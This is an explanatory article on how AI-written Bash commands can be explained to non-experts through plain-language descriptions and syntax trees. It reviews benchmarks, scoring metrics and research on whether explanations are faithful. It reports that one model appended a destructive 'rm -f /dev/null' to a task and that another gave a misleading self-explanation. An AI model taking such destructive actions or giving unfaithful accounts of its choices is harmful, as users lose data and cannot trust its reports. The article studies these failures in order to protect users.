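# Explaining AI-generated shell commands to non-experts: plain-language back-translation and syntax trees

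## Shell commands and why they are hard to check

A shell is a program that reads lines of text, called shell commands, and runs the programs they name. The usual shell on Linux is Bash (the Bourne-Again Shell), which people use to copy and delete files, install software, control running programs and manage networks. Most computer users never learn the notation. Since about 2017, researchers have built systems that turn ordinary English requests into commands, and large language models now do this routinely. Some systems suggest a command for the user to run, while AI agents can run it themselves, often after asking permission. In both cases, the person deciding whether to run the command may be a non-expert who knows what they want done but cannot reliably read the command. Researchers have proposed helping non-experts with back-translations, which are plain-language descriptions produced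 from the command, and syntax trees, which are diagrams of how the command's parts fit together.

### The parts of a command

The first word of a command usually names a utility, the program to run. Flags change what the utility does, and arguments specify what it acts on. In `cp -R photos backup`, the utility is `cp` (copy), the flag `-R` makes it copy a folder and its contents, and `photos` and `backup` are the arguments. Without `-R`, `cp` will not copy the folder at all. Some flags take a value, as in `-maxdepth 1`. The same flag can have different effects in different utilities. For example, `-r` makes `grep` search subfolders but makes `sort` reverse its order.

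Before it runs the utility, the shell rewrites parts of the line. The wildcard `*` stands for any string of characters, so the shell replaces `*.log` with the names of all files in the current folder that end in `.log`. Quotation marks prevent this. Text in single quotes reaches the utility exactly as typed, but inside double quotes the shell still acts on a few characters, including the dollar sign and the backquote. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong, in which the task is to write a file whose text contains the word "date" between backquotes. The obvious command puts the text in double quotes, so the shell runs the `date` program and inserts its output where the word should be.

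A pipe, written `|`, feeds the output of one utility into the next. In its manual for `find`, the utility that searches for files, the free-software project GNU (2024) discusses this line:

`find /var/tmp/stuff -mtime +90 -print | xargs /bin/rm`

Here `find` lists old files, and `xargs` passes their names to `rm`, which deletes them. The command looks fine and usually works, but `xargs` splits its input at spaces, so `rm` receives a file called `old report` as two names. If a different file called `old` is in the same folder, `rm` deletes that one. Adding `-print0` to `find` and `-0` to `xargs` fixes this, but a non-expert is unlikely to guess what these flags do by looking at them.

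### One request and three commands

Suppose a user asks an AI system to "delete the .log files in this folder that are more than 30 days old". Log files record what programs do, and they accumulate over time. The system might return any of these three commands.

| | Command |
|---|---|
| A | `find . -maxdepth 1 -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` |
| B | `find . -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` |
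| C | `find . -delete -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30` |

The `find` utility goes through a folder one item at a time. For each item, it processes the flags from left to right and moves on to the next item if a test fails. In command A, the dot means the current folder, and `-maxdepth 1` keeps `find` from looking inside subfolders. The test `-type f` accepts only regular files, `-name '*.log'` accepts only names that end in `.log`, and `-mtime +30` accepts only files whose contents last changed more than 30 days ago. If an item passes all three tests, `find` reaches `-delete` and deletes it.

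Command A does what the user asked, with a few minor qualifications. According to the Linux manual page *find(1)*, `find` counts age in whole 24-hour periods and ignores any fraction, so `+30` matches only files at least 31 days old, and a file that is thirty and a half days old is kept. The pattern also matches hidden files, whose names begin with a dot, but misses `APP.LOG` because `-name` is case-sensitive. Few users would object to any of this, so A can be treated as correct.

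Command B lacks `-maxdepth 1`, so `find` also searches every subfolder and deletes the old logs there. B would be correct if the user meant "this folder and everything under it", but it is wrong under the ordinary reading of the request.

Command C has the same flags as B in a different order. No test comes before `-delete`, so `find` deletes each item before checking whether it is an old log file. GNU says that a similar command, `find dirname -delete -name quux`, "almost certainly does not do what the user intended". Command C also deletes subfolders. The `-delete` flag can remove only empty folders, but it makes `find` process a folder's contents before the folder itself, so each folder is empty by the time `find` tries to delete it. `find` reorders some tests for speed, but only where the overall effect stays the same, so it does not move C's tests ahead of `-delete`.

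On a small folder with five files, the three commands would do the following:

| File | Last changed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `app.log` | 45 days ago | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| `late.log` | 30½ days ago | keeps | keeps | deletes |
| `new.log` | 2 days ago | keeps | keeps | deletes |
| `notes.txt` | 45 days ago | keeps | keeps | deletes |
| `archive/app.log` | 200 days ago | keeps | deletes | deletes |

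C also removes the `archive` folder. None of the three commands moves files to the trash, so the user can usually recover a deleted file only from a backup.

### Why a wrong command is easy to miss

Command C has caused real data loss. In early 2022, in a thread on the `find` mailing list titled *Docs for find -delete out of sync*, admin4 (2022) reported running `find . -delete -name "*f25020672.avi*"` and losing everything in the folder. The user bet that 90% of people shown the line would expect it to delete only the files with that name. Nobody has measured this, and the guess came from someone who had just lost their files, but it is easy to believe because the line, read as English, seems to mean exactly that.

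The maintainers had few solutions to suggest, and the manual already warned against putting `-delete` first. Youngman (2022) replied that `find` could in theory print a message that the name test does nothing, "but all those files would still have been deleted". The only other measure Youngman could think of was to make people pass a quiz before their first use. Voelker (2022) sympathized and described a personal habit of always testing first what a `find` command would delete. GNU's notes on `-delete` similarly advise trying the command with `-print` in its place. This is good advice, but users need to know which part of the command to change.

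Smaller differences than the one between B and C can matter as much. Changing `+30` to `-30` in command A makes it delete the recent logs and keep the old ones. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on Bash, reports that changing one flag can produce vastly different output, and that two commands with no text in common can do identical work. How closely a command resembles one that someone already trusts is therefore weak evidence of whether it does the same thing.

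Some mistakes show up only on certain days. Elder (2020), in *find command wildcard globbing*, found `find` commands with an unquoted wildcard, such as `find . -name *.jpg`, in all four of the top Google results for "find command linux". Take the quotation marks off `'*.log'` in command B and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the current folder holds no `.log` file of its own, Bash passes the pattern along unchanged and the command works as before.
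- If it holds exactly one, say `new.log`, Bash substitutes that name, and `find` then looks only for files called `new.log`, here and in every subfolder.
- If it holds two or more, `find` stops with an error.

A user who tried the command once in the first situation would have every reason to trust it in the second.

A command can also fail without reporting that it failed. When a program ends, it returns a number to the shell, called its exit code, and zero means success. In tests by Li and colleagues, between 23% and 47% of the commands that left the wrong result behind still returned zero. A program or an AI agent that checks only the exit code would count all of those as successful.

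### Translating English into Bash

Xi Victoria Lin and colleagues produced the first widely used data for the task. In 2017 they built Tellina, a neural network that turned English sentences into Bash commands, which anyone could try on the web. The following year they released NL2Bash, which pairs more than 9,000 English descriptions with matching commands and covers over 100 utilities. The NLC2CMD competition, held in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, built on both. Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021) describe the competition in *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition*.

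Twenty teams signed up. Their systems received an English description of a task and could answer with up to five commands, each with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. The final test set had more than 1,800 examples. To score an answer, the organisers compared it with a reference command. The wrong utility earned −1. For the right utility the score depended on the flags, and for a command without pipes it comes to

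score = ½ × (1 + (2 × shared − distinct) ÷ larger)

where "shared" is the number of flags the two commands have in common, "distinct" the number of different flags across both, and "larger" the flag count of whichever command has more. The organisers then multiplied the result by the system's confidence. A perfect answer scored 1.

The score did not depend on arguments or the order of the flags. If the reference is command A, which has five flags, and command B has four of them, B scores ½ × (1 + (8 − 5) ÷ 5), or 0.8. Command C also has four of the five, so it gets the same score. If B were the reference, C would get full marks because the two have the same flags. A command that deletes the wrong log files can therefore get the same score as one that deletes everything.

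The organisers knew the score was crude. Running each command and comparing the results would have been better, but every test would have needed a sealed-off environment, and they were working to a conference timetable. They also argued that people often look up the utility and flags first and fill in the arguments afterwards, so a command with gaps can still help. The improvements they discussed for later rounds included a heavier penalty for wrong commands that change the state of the machine.

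The winning team, Magnum, scored 0.532 on the scale from −1 to 1. Tellina, which the organisers entered as a baseline without retraining it for the new score, got 0.138. Magnum's system combined five transformer models, the type of network also used in today's language models, but it still made elementary mistakes. For "copy a folder", it first suggested `cp` without `-R`.

These scores are now out of date, and the metric behind them did poorly in a later test. Westenfelder and colleagues tested it on 300 pairs of commands that do the same job and 300 pairs that do not, counting any pair that scored at least 0.75 as equivalent. The metric recognised only 20% of the truly equivalent pairs. By the formula, B and C would both score high enough to count as equivalent to A.

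### How well models translate now

Newer tests mostly run the commands. Westenfelder and colleagues manually checked the 224 tasks in InterCode, an earlier test of this kind, and found that just over half were faulty or duplicates. They then assembled 300 tasks with two checked commands for each. The best model they tried, an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 74% right. A mistake can be easy to miss when the rest of the answer is correct. In one failure, a small Llama model was asked to remove all empty folders from a certain place. It wrote a suitable `find` command but then added `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes a special file that many programs rely on. This corrupted the test machine. The paper recommends against using model-written commands without human verification.

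Models have improved a great deal since. Li and colleagues built 56 tasks, most of them around the quoting problems that trip up Bash users. Six commercially hosted models, tested in 2026, solved between 95.4% and 99.3% when the command went straight to the shell. But the tasks specify the required result down to the last character, so the models had little room to misread what a person meant. When the researchers passed the same commands through a second round of shell processing, as happens when one machine sends a command to another, success fell by 55 to 73 percentage points across eight model set-ups. Telling the model about the extra step in advance recovered 30 to 61 points for six of the eight set-ups but did not help the other two.

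A larger test from the same year is harder to interpret. *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 773 one-line tasks, and many of them, including both the small Llama 3.2 3B and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, passed about 93% of the functional tests. The paper attributes this shared ceiling to 54 tasks whose tests always fail. Other tests must have accepted invalid commands, because the tiny Llama 3.2 1B passed 89.9% of the functional tests although only 84.2% of its commands were valid Bash. The 93% is therefore probably too high. The paper also used ShellCheck, a program that flags risky habits such as missing quotation marks, many of which do no harm until a file has an awkward name. About 32% of DeepSeek-V3.2's one-line commands failed either ShellCheck or the basic syntax check.

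For a clearly worded one-line request, the best current models very likely produce a working command more than nine times in ten. But someone about to press Enter cannot use that average to determine whether the command on the screen is A or C.

Agarwal and colleagues had already raised this problem in the closing pages of their report. They wrote that the competition had not examined what happens after the user receives a suggestion, and that users who are not experts in every utility may be unable to choose between commands or foresee the consequences. They briefly suggested drawing the command's abstract syntax tree or using back-translation to turn the command back into ordinary language, but they tested neither idea.

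## What an explanation of a command can be about

An explanation of a shell command can answer at least four different questions: what the command means, why the system chose it, what it will do on this machine, and whether it fits the request. A true answer to one may not answer the others. For example, an explanation can correctly describe command B as deleting old logs from the current folder and every subfolder, but not mention that the user asked only about "this folder".

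| Question | A true answer for command B |
|---|---|
| What does it mean? | Delete regular files in the current folder and all its subfolders if their names end in `.log` and their contents last changed at least 31 days ago |
| Why did the system choose it? | For example: most of the commands it learned from, for requests like this one, search subfolders |
| What will it do here? | Delete `app.log` and `archive/app.log` |
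| Does it fit the request? | No, unless the user meant to include subfolders |

B means the same thing everywhere, but its effect depends on the files and folders present when it runs. In a folder without subfolders, B does exactly what A does. Agarwal and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered scoring commands by running them. If a folder contains only `.txt` files, a command that deletes everything and one that deletes `.txt` files both leave it empty. A list of the files B would delete today is therefore a poor guide for someone who saves B and runs it again next month, after adding an `archive` folder.

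The reason for the choice is even less useful to a user deciding whether to run the command. If the system picked B over A because its training examples mostly searched subfolders, that fully explains the choice, but the user still does not know whether B fits the request. That depends on what the user had in mind, which is not in the command.

Users can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in explainable AI (XAI), where users infer incorrect things that an explanation does not convey. It proposes pairing explanations so that one makes up for the gaps in another. With shell commands, a user who reads "I used `find` because you want to delete files by age" might assume that the system has also checked the rest of the command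 against the request.

### Faithful, plausible, clear and persuasive

An explanation of a command is faithful if it is true of the command and omits nothing that matters to the user's decision. "Deletes `.log` files more than 30 days old from this folder" is true of command B, but it omits that B also deletes such files from subfolders. A user who relied on it would approve the wrong command.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call these two requirements soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). They gave 17 people without a computer science background explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness and completeness, then scored how well each person understood the system. Three of the four best scorers had the soundest and most complete version. This is only a hint, because each version had only about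 four people, but the researchers had expected that version to overwhelm people. An explanation of a command can be shorter than an explanation of a whole system because it can skip details that would not change the decision, such as, for most users, how `find` rounds the age of a file.

Much of the research on AI explanations uses "faithful" more narrowly, for explanations of a model's choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Researchers sometimes call plausibility persuasiveness, but separating the two is useful for commands. A plausible explanation seems right to the reader, and a persuasive one gets the reader to run the command. A clear explanation is easy to understand. Command C deletes everything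 in the folder, but suppose a system described it as "deletes `.log` files more than 30 days old from this folder and its subfolders". That description is clear, it is plausible because it closely echoes the request, and it would probably persuade many people to run C.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings measure only how plausible an explanation is. People cannot judge whether an explanation of a model's reasoning is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Descriptions of commands are easier to check. Someone who knows Bash can compare the description with the command, then run the command in a test folder to see whether the description was right. The non-expert reading the description cannot do this, but the people who build the system can, and user ratings are no substitute for these checks. Word-overlap scores are no substitute either.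 *Bash-Commenter* (2026), a system that writes comments for Bash code, was evaluated with scores that measure how many words a comment shares with a reference comment, but "in this folder" and "in this folder and its subfolders" share most of their words even though they mean different things.

### Asking the model why it chose a command

The easiest way to get a reason for a command is to ask the model that wrote it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that such self-explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful. They say a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. On this view, the model composes a justification on request, and users should examine it as they would an argument.

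There is also evidence that self-explanations carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain features has heart disease, and to explain the answer. A second model then predicted what the first would answer about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured

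gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions, contrary to what Herrewijnen and colleagues argue.

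But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

None of these questions involved shell commands. A good score on the test means that the explanation helps predict what the model would do with a similar request. That could help a user looking at command B word the next request better, but they would still have to work out whether B deletes the right files.

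### Matching the request to the manual

The most detailed attempt to explain the choice of a shell command is Bharadwaj and Shevade's *Explainable Natural Language to Bash Translation using Abstract Syntax Tree* (2021), published the year after the NLC2CMD competition. They noted that programmers check the manual when unsure which utility to use. They built a system that does something similar and shows which words in the request matched which words in the manual.

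One of their examples is "Recursively change ownership of all files in /path/to/dir to root", and the correct command is `chown -R root /path/to/dir`. To prepare the command for training, the system replaces its arguments with general labels and parses it into a syntax tree. Each node of the tree has a structure, such as "utility", and usually a value, such as "chown". The system then writes the tree level by level as a sequence, with two items per node. The sequence for this command begins "root, dummy, utility, chown", where "root" is the top of the tree and "dummy" is filler because the top node has no value. A transformer learns to produce such sequences from English requests, and the system converts each finished sequence back into a command. Extra inputs help the transformer track each item's level in the tree and its parent node.

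Because "utility" always comes just before the utility's name, the system knows when it is about to choose a utility. At that point it brings in the manual, using convolution filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide along a text one to six words at a time. Each filter gives every group of words a number between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the filter's highest number. The request thus becomes a list of numbers, v, with one number per filter. The manual text for each utility becomes a similar list, w. The system compares the two lists by their cosine similarity:

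similarity = (v · w) ÷ (|v| × |w|)

Here v · w means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |v| and |w| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The similarity is close to 1 when the same filters respond to both texts in about the same proportions. The system multiplies each utility's similarity by a learned weight and adds the result to the transformer's score for that utility. During training, a penalty pushes the similarity up for utilities in the correct command and down for all others.

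To explain its choice, the system finds the filters that contributed most to the similarity and the phrases that triggered them. It displays the matches in an alignment matrix, a grid with the words of the request down the side and the words of the manual text across the top. Lighter areas mark phrases that more filters matched. For the utility `tree`, which lists the contents of folders, the system linked "recursively print all files" in the request to "list" in the manual, although they share no words.

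The alignment matrix depends only on the request and the manual text for the utility. Commands A, B and C all use `find` for the same request, so they would have the same matrix. It could help explain why the system chose `find` over another utility, but it would not reflect the missing `-maxdepth 1` in B or the misplaced `-delete` in C.

Even as an account of why the system chose the utility, the matrix is incomplete, because the similarity is only one part of the utility's score. The results suggest that it may be a small part. Bharadwaj and Shevade took the competition's data and removed every command that contained a pipe or had another command nested inside it, which left 3,203 pairs of requests and commands. They trained on about 2,600 pairs at a time, along with descriptions of 116 utilities, and used the competition's metric. These are the averages over ten runs, with standard deviations:

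| System | Score (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, an older type of neural network | 0.594 ± 0.032 |
| T5-small, a general-purpose language model trained further on this data | 0.639 ± 0.027 |
| One of the five models in Magnum's winning system | 0.685 ± 0.027 |
| Bharadwaj and Shevade's full system | 0.651 ± 0.017 |
| The same without the manual-page matching | 0.630 ± 0.072 |
| The same without information about levels in the tree | 0.597 ± 0.052 |
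| The same without information about parent nodes | 0.503 ± 0.154 |

The full system scored nearly as well as Magnum, which generates the command directly and offers no explanation. Leaving out the manual-page matching lowered the score by only 0.021, well within the variation between runs. The transformer apparently chose utilities almost as well without this matching, which is the part of the system that the matrix describes.

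Bharadwaj and Shevade write that the matrices could help developers gain confidence in the system, but they report no test with users. Their evidence is a set of example matrices for `tree` and `find`, plus displays for five other utilities that show which words of the manual text matter most. For `wget`, which downloads files, the system picked out "network downloader". These displays are sensible, and a beginner might learn from them. But confidence is useful only if it is higher for right commands than for wrong ones, and a matrix that is identical for A and C cannot produce that difference.

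A display of this kind can also give readers the wrong idea of how a system works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text classifiers in which one component highlights some words and another decides using only those words. The highlights are faithful in that sense. Yet for one such classifier, which judged whether film reviews were positive, a separate network could use the positions of the highlights alone to predict the decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The positions may have carried a signal that no reader would think to look for. Similarly, a reader who sees "recursively print all files" linked to "list" will probably assume that the system understood the phrase, but the matrix shows only that some filters responded to both.

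Later work has mostly used these techniques for other purposes. *Efficient Constituency Tree based Encoding for Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Bharadwaj and Shevade, 2022) used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, to check that a smaller and faster model had captured the structure of the problem. Yu and colleagues' DocCGen retrieves documentation before it writes code, to avoid syntax errors. Shell-AI, which suggests commands, has a mode that breaks a command into parts and cites manual pages where possible. This mode explains what the command means, including its flags, which the alignment matrix does not cover.

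### Past examples and better wording

A system can also explain its choice by showing a similar past example. One team in the NLC2CMD competition used no neural network. Its program looked for stored requests that shared words with the new one, giving more weight to rare words, and returned the commands paired with the closest matches. It scored 0.429, against Magnum's 0.532, and took about 10 milliseconds. An upload error kept the team's best version, which scored 0.472, off the leaderboard. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the program could also show users the example behind each suggestion, an idea they credit to AInix, a 2019 project by David Gros. The team thought this could help users judge how reliable a suggestion was, but they report no test of it.

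For this type of system, the example is the reason for the choice. It also lets a non-expert compare two English sentences, which is much easier than reading Bash. If B came with the stored request "delete all .log files under the current folder that are older than 30 days", the word "under" might make the user think of subfolders. The user would still have to trust that the stored command matched its description, and in such collections it does not always match. A language model does not normally copy its answer from one stored example, so showing a similar past request next to its command might be helpful, but that example would not be the reason for the model's choice.

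Counterfactual explanations describe what the user could have written to get the desired result. *Counterfactual Explanations for Natural Language Interfaces* (Tolkachev, Zdancewic and colleagues, 2022) tested them in a simulated maze, where people told an agent to find and move objects. The system accepted only a limited set of sentences. "Go to the blue circle" failed because the system's word for the object was "ball". The researchers' program took the user's sentence and a demonstration of the goal, and searched for the most similar sentence that would make the agent achieve that goal. In this case it found "Go to the blue ball".

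Over the last ten of 17 tasks, the system correctly interpreted 50.8% of the sentences from people who saw an explanation after each attempt, compared with 10.2% from people who saw none. Simpler explanations worked almost as well. The figure was 49.2% when the program ignored the demonstration and returned the most similar sentence it could find, and 46.2% when it used the demonstration but ignored the user's wording. Most of the benefit seems to have come from showing people examples of sentences that the system understood. The full method's advantage was larger when 50 people picked the explanation closest in meaning to someone's original sentence. They chose its explanation 41.4% of the time, compared with 34.0% and 24.6% for the simpler ones.

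Current language models could handle both "circle" and "ball", so users of a shell assistant have less need to learn its vocabulary. They may need to learn which details to mention. A useful counterfactual explanation for B would be "if you had added 'but not in subfolders', you would have got A". But reliably offering the right correction requires knowing what the user wanted, which is why Tolkachev and colleagues asked for a demonstration. With shell commands, the user might have to mark the files that should disappear. This would take extra work, but the system could then check the command directly.

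### The argument for explaining commands

Back-translations and syntax trees are both derived from the command, and mainly concern what it means. The argument that they protect non-experts can be broken into five premises:

1. The user can recognise what they wanted.
2. The explanation is faithful.
3. The command's text contains what matters to the decision.
4. The user reads and understands the explanation.
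5. The user then rejects wrong commands without rejecting right ones.

For an explanation to work as intended on a given command, all five have to hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

Premise 1 is false for a user who sees accurate descriptions of A and B side by side and cannot say which one they asked for. This can happen when the request leaves open a detail the user never considered. Someone who wants to get rid of old logs may not know that the subfolders contain some, or whether another program needs them. Sometimes an open detail is harmless. Agarwal and colleagues give the example "add my username to this user group", where the system could leave a blank for the name or add a step that looks it up. Most users would presumably accept either.

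Premise 2 is false whenever a description contains a mistake that matters or leaves out something like B's subfolders. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can omit or invent details when they put technical explanations into plain language, even when the original explanations are accurate. One bad description does not discredit a whole system, so the important question is how often descriptions have these faults, especially when the command is wrong.

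Premise 3 is false if the same text can be safe on one machine and harmful on another. The unquoted wildcard is one counterexample, because its meaning depends on the files in the folder. An alias is another, because it makes the shell replace a command name with other text, so a familiar name can run something unexpected. Agarwal and colleagues mention that attackers have used aliases this way. A preview of the command's effects does not depend on this premise, but it has other limits.

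Premise 4 can be tested by asking people, after they have read the explanation, which files the command will delete. The premise is false if they skipped the text, did not know a term such as "recursively", or read something into it that was not there. Asking whether they liked the explanation would not be enough. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a study of explanations of the data used to train AI systems, found that people felt more comfortable with summaries, but that comfort was a poor sign that an explanation was adequate. Giving people more detail all at once did not reliably improve their critiques. People who could open the details step by step took in much more, and reported about as much mental effort as those who read summaries.

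Testing premise 5 requires counting both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. An explanation that frightened people into refusing every command would prevent all wrong approvals but be useless. An explanation can also fail by making people accept more commands, whether right or wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was incorrect, an effect that one group of researchers calls "adversarial helpfulness".

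Premise 5 can also hold when premise 2 does not. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlights would look odder when it was wrong, but the highlights would not reflect how it reached its answers. Better decisions in an experiment therefore do not show that the explanations were faithful, so someone still has to check the descriptions against the commands.

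## Back-translation: describing a command in plain language

Back-translation takes a command and produces a plain-language description of what it does. In symbols,

description = D(command)

where D is the describer, the person or program that writes the description. The describer can be a set of fixed templates, a neural network built for the task, or a general language model such as GPT-4. The request is not one of the inputs, so the user can treat the description as separate evidence about the command and compare it with what they asked for.

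### An older use: making training data

The term "back-translation" comes from machine translation, where it refers to a way of creating training data. To train a system that translates German into English, researchers need many pairs of matching sentences. Such pairs are scarce, but English text on its own is plentiful. The researchers therefore train a second system to translate English into German, run it on the English text, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. The German may be clumsy, but the English that the first system learns to produce is genuine. When Agarwal and colleagues proposed back-translation as a way to explain commands, they cited *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, a 2018 paper by Sergey Edunov and colleagues about this older use.

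Researchers had already applied the older use of back-translation, making training data, to Bash. In the NLC2CMD competition, the team Jb used it to make 78,000 extra training examples and came third. Members of the winning team, Magnum, later tried it with automatically generated commands. In *NL2CMD*, Fu, Teng and colleagues (2023) collected the flags and arguments of 38 utilities from their manual pages and combined them into more than a million commands. They ran each command on a virtual machine and kept those that finished within half a second with an exit code of zero. Further filtering left 71,705 commands. These had no matching English requests, so the researchers trained the Magnum model in reverse, from command to English, on the NL2Bash pairs and had it write a sentence for each command.

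Adding the generated data did not improve the model. On the competition's scale from −1 to 1, it scored 0.523 on NL2Bash commands when trained on NL2Bash, 0.48 when trained on both datasets, and −0.13 when trained only on the generated one. Fu and colleagues suspect that the English descriptions were inaccurate. The generated commands combined utilities and flags in ways that never occur in NL2Bash, so the reverse model had no examples to teach it what those combinations meant. They then had ChatGPT generate commands and translate them into English, which took three days, compared with two months for the first method. A model trained on the ChatGPT pairs scored about 0.10 on NL2Bash commands. Some of that gain may come from better commands, since ChatGPT wrote those too.

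A bad description of a command matters more than a bad back-translation in machine translation, because a user may run the command after reading it, while nobody acts on one faulty example among thousands. If describers do worst on unusual combinations of flags, as Fu and colleagues suspected, they will often describe wrong commands badly, because many wrong commands, including command C, are unusual.

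### What the describer sees

A describer that receives only the command has to work out what the command means. If it also receives the request, it can produce a convincing description by rewording the request. For the request about old log files, it might write "Removes log files older than 30 days from the current folder". This is a good description of command A, but the describer could write the same sentence for B or C, which would not help the user tell the three commands apart.

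A description written without seeing the user's request may use different words from the user's and may not focus on the details the user cares about. Manual pages are safer to add than the request, because they contain facts about the command and nothing about what this user wanted.

Even a describer that sees only the command can guess what its author intended. It might describe `mv photos backup` as "backing up the photos" because of the folder's name, but `mv` moves the photos without leaving a copy in their original place. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake with a Python program that printed customers' names and wallet balances. The researchers changed the program to print the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 still described it as printing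 wallet balances.

Often the same model writes both the command and the description. If it does both in one conversation, the request is still in its context, and it may describe the request instead of the command. Starting a new conversation that contains only the command solves this problem, but the model may make the same mistake twice. For example, a model that wrongly treats `-delete` as applying only to files that pass the tests, wherever the flag appears, can write command C and then describe it as deleting old logs.

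Suppose that 5% of commands are wrong and 5% of descriptions are wrong. If the errors are independent, 1 in 400 commands is both wrong and wrongly described. If both errors always come from the same misunderstanding, the rate is 1 in 20. The descriptions are 95% accurate in both cases, so a designer cannot judge from accuracy alone how well they would protect users.

Using a different model as the describer should help, but models may share misunderstandings. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested how well language models judge whether code is correct. All the judges underestimated the correctness of human-written code, but on average they overestimated the correctness of code from every model tested. When a judge accepted faulty code, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that it missed wrong behaviour. Judging code is a different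 task from describing it, but a describer that misses the same behaviour will leave it out of the description.

### Four ways a description can relate to a command

An exact description contains only claims that follow from the command, and it leaves out nothing that matters to the user's decision. An over-specified description adds a claim that the command does not establish, although the claim may happen to be true. An under-specified description is true as far as it goes but leaves out something that matters. An incorrect description contradicts the command. Here is one of each for command B, which deletes old logs from the current folder and all its subfolders:

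| Relation | Description of command B | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Deletes `.log` files last changed at least 31 days ago from this folder and all its subfolders | None |
| Over-specified | Deletes unused `.log` files last changed at least 31 days ago from this folder and all its subfolders | `find` does not check whether a program still uses a file |
| Under-specified | Deletes `.log` files last changed at least 31 days ago | The subfolders are missing |
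| Incorrect | Deletes `.log` files last changed at least 31 days ago from this folder and leaves its subfolders alone | The command also deletes files from the subfolders |

Only the exact description is faithful. A user who asked about "this folder" will probably assume that the under-specified description refers to that folder too. The word "unused" in the over-specified description could lead to a bad decision if it reassures someone who was worried about deleting a log that a program still needs. Nobody can tell whether the files are unused by reading the command, because that depends on the machine. A description can be both over-specified and under-specified, as in "Deletes unused `.log` files".

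Omission seems to be the most common fault. For *Bash-Commenter*, two experts examined 100 of the system's comments that had been rated low for correctness, half on single-line commands and half on longer scripts. In each half, 64% of the comments left something out or were too general. Among the comments on single-line commands, the most common problem was failing to mention what a flag or other parameter did (38%). 24% gave the wrong purpose for the code, and 8% included invented details, which can make a description over-specified or incorrect. *ReFEree* (2026), a method for checking code summaries, counts unrelated content as a separate type of error, alongside wrong names, wrong data types and wrong accounts of what the code does.

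### How a fluent description can miss the order of the parts

Consider this description of command C:

"This command deletes regular files in this folder and its subfolders if their names end in `.log` and their contents last changed at least 31 days ago."

It is fluent and covers every flag, and it would be an exact description of B. For C it is badly wrong, because `-delete` comes before the conditions. A describer can make this mistake while translating each flag correctly. It only has to arrange the translations in the usual English order, with the conditions first and the deletion last. An exact description of C has to put the effect of the order into words:

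"This command deletes everything in this folder, including all subfolders and their contents. The conditions on type, name and age have no effect, because they come after the deletion."

Explaining the command one part at a time does not solve the problem. The list for C would contain the same entries as the list for B, in a different order, and every entry would be true. A reader who does not know that the order matters would have no reason to notice the difference.

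The describer also has to recognise when the order makes no difference. Swapping `-type f` and `-name '*.log'` in command B does not change which files it deletes, so the description should stay the same.

### Raconteur, a system for explaining shell commands

In *RACONTEUR*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a language model they trained specifically to explain shell commands. They presented it at NDSS 2025, a security conference. It is meant for security analysts who review commands that an automatic system has flagged as possible attacks. They assume that an analyst has basic security skills and can tell from a plain description whether a command is malicious.

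Describing a command in plain language is hard partly because commands that look alike can do different things. In one example from the Raconteur paper, an attacker's command that connects to a distant computer and gives it control of the shell looks much like a harmless command that checks whether a server is working. Raconteur explains each part of the attacker's command, summarizes the whole, and labels the attacker's purpose.

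**Behaviour and purpose.** One part of the system describes what the command does. A second part takes that description and looks for the closest match in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and about 200 techniques for achieving them. A small neural network, V, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then chooses

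technique = the i for which similarity(V(d), V(sᵢ)) is highest

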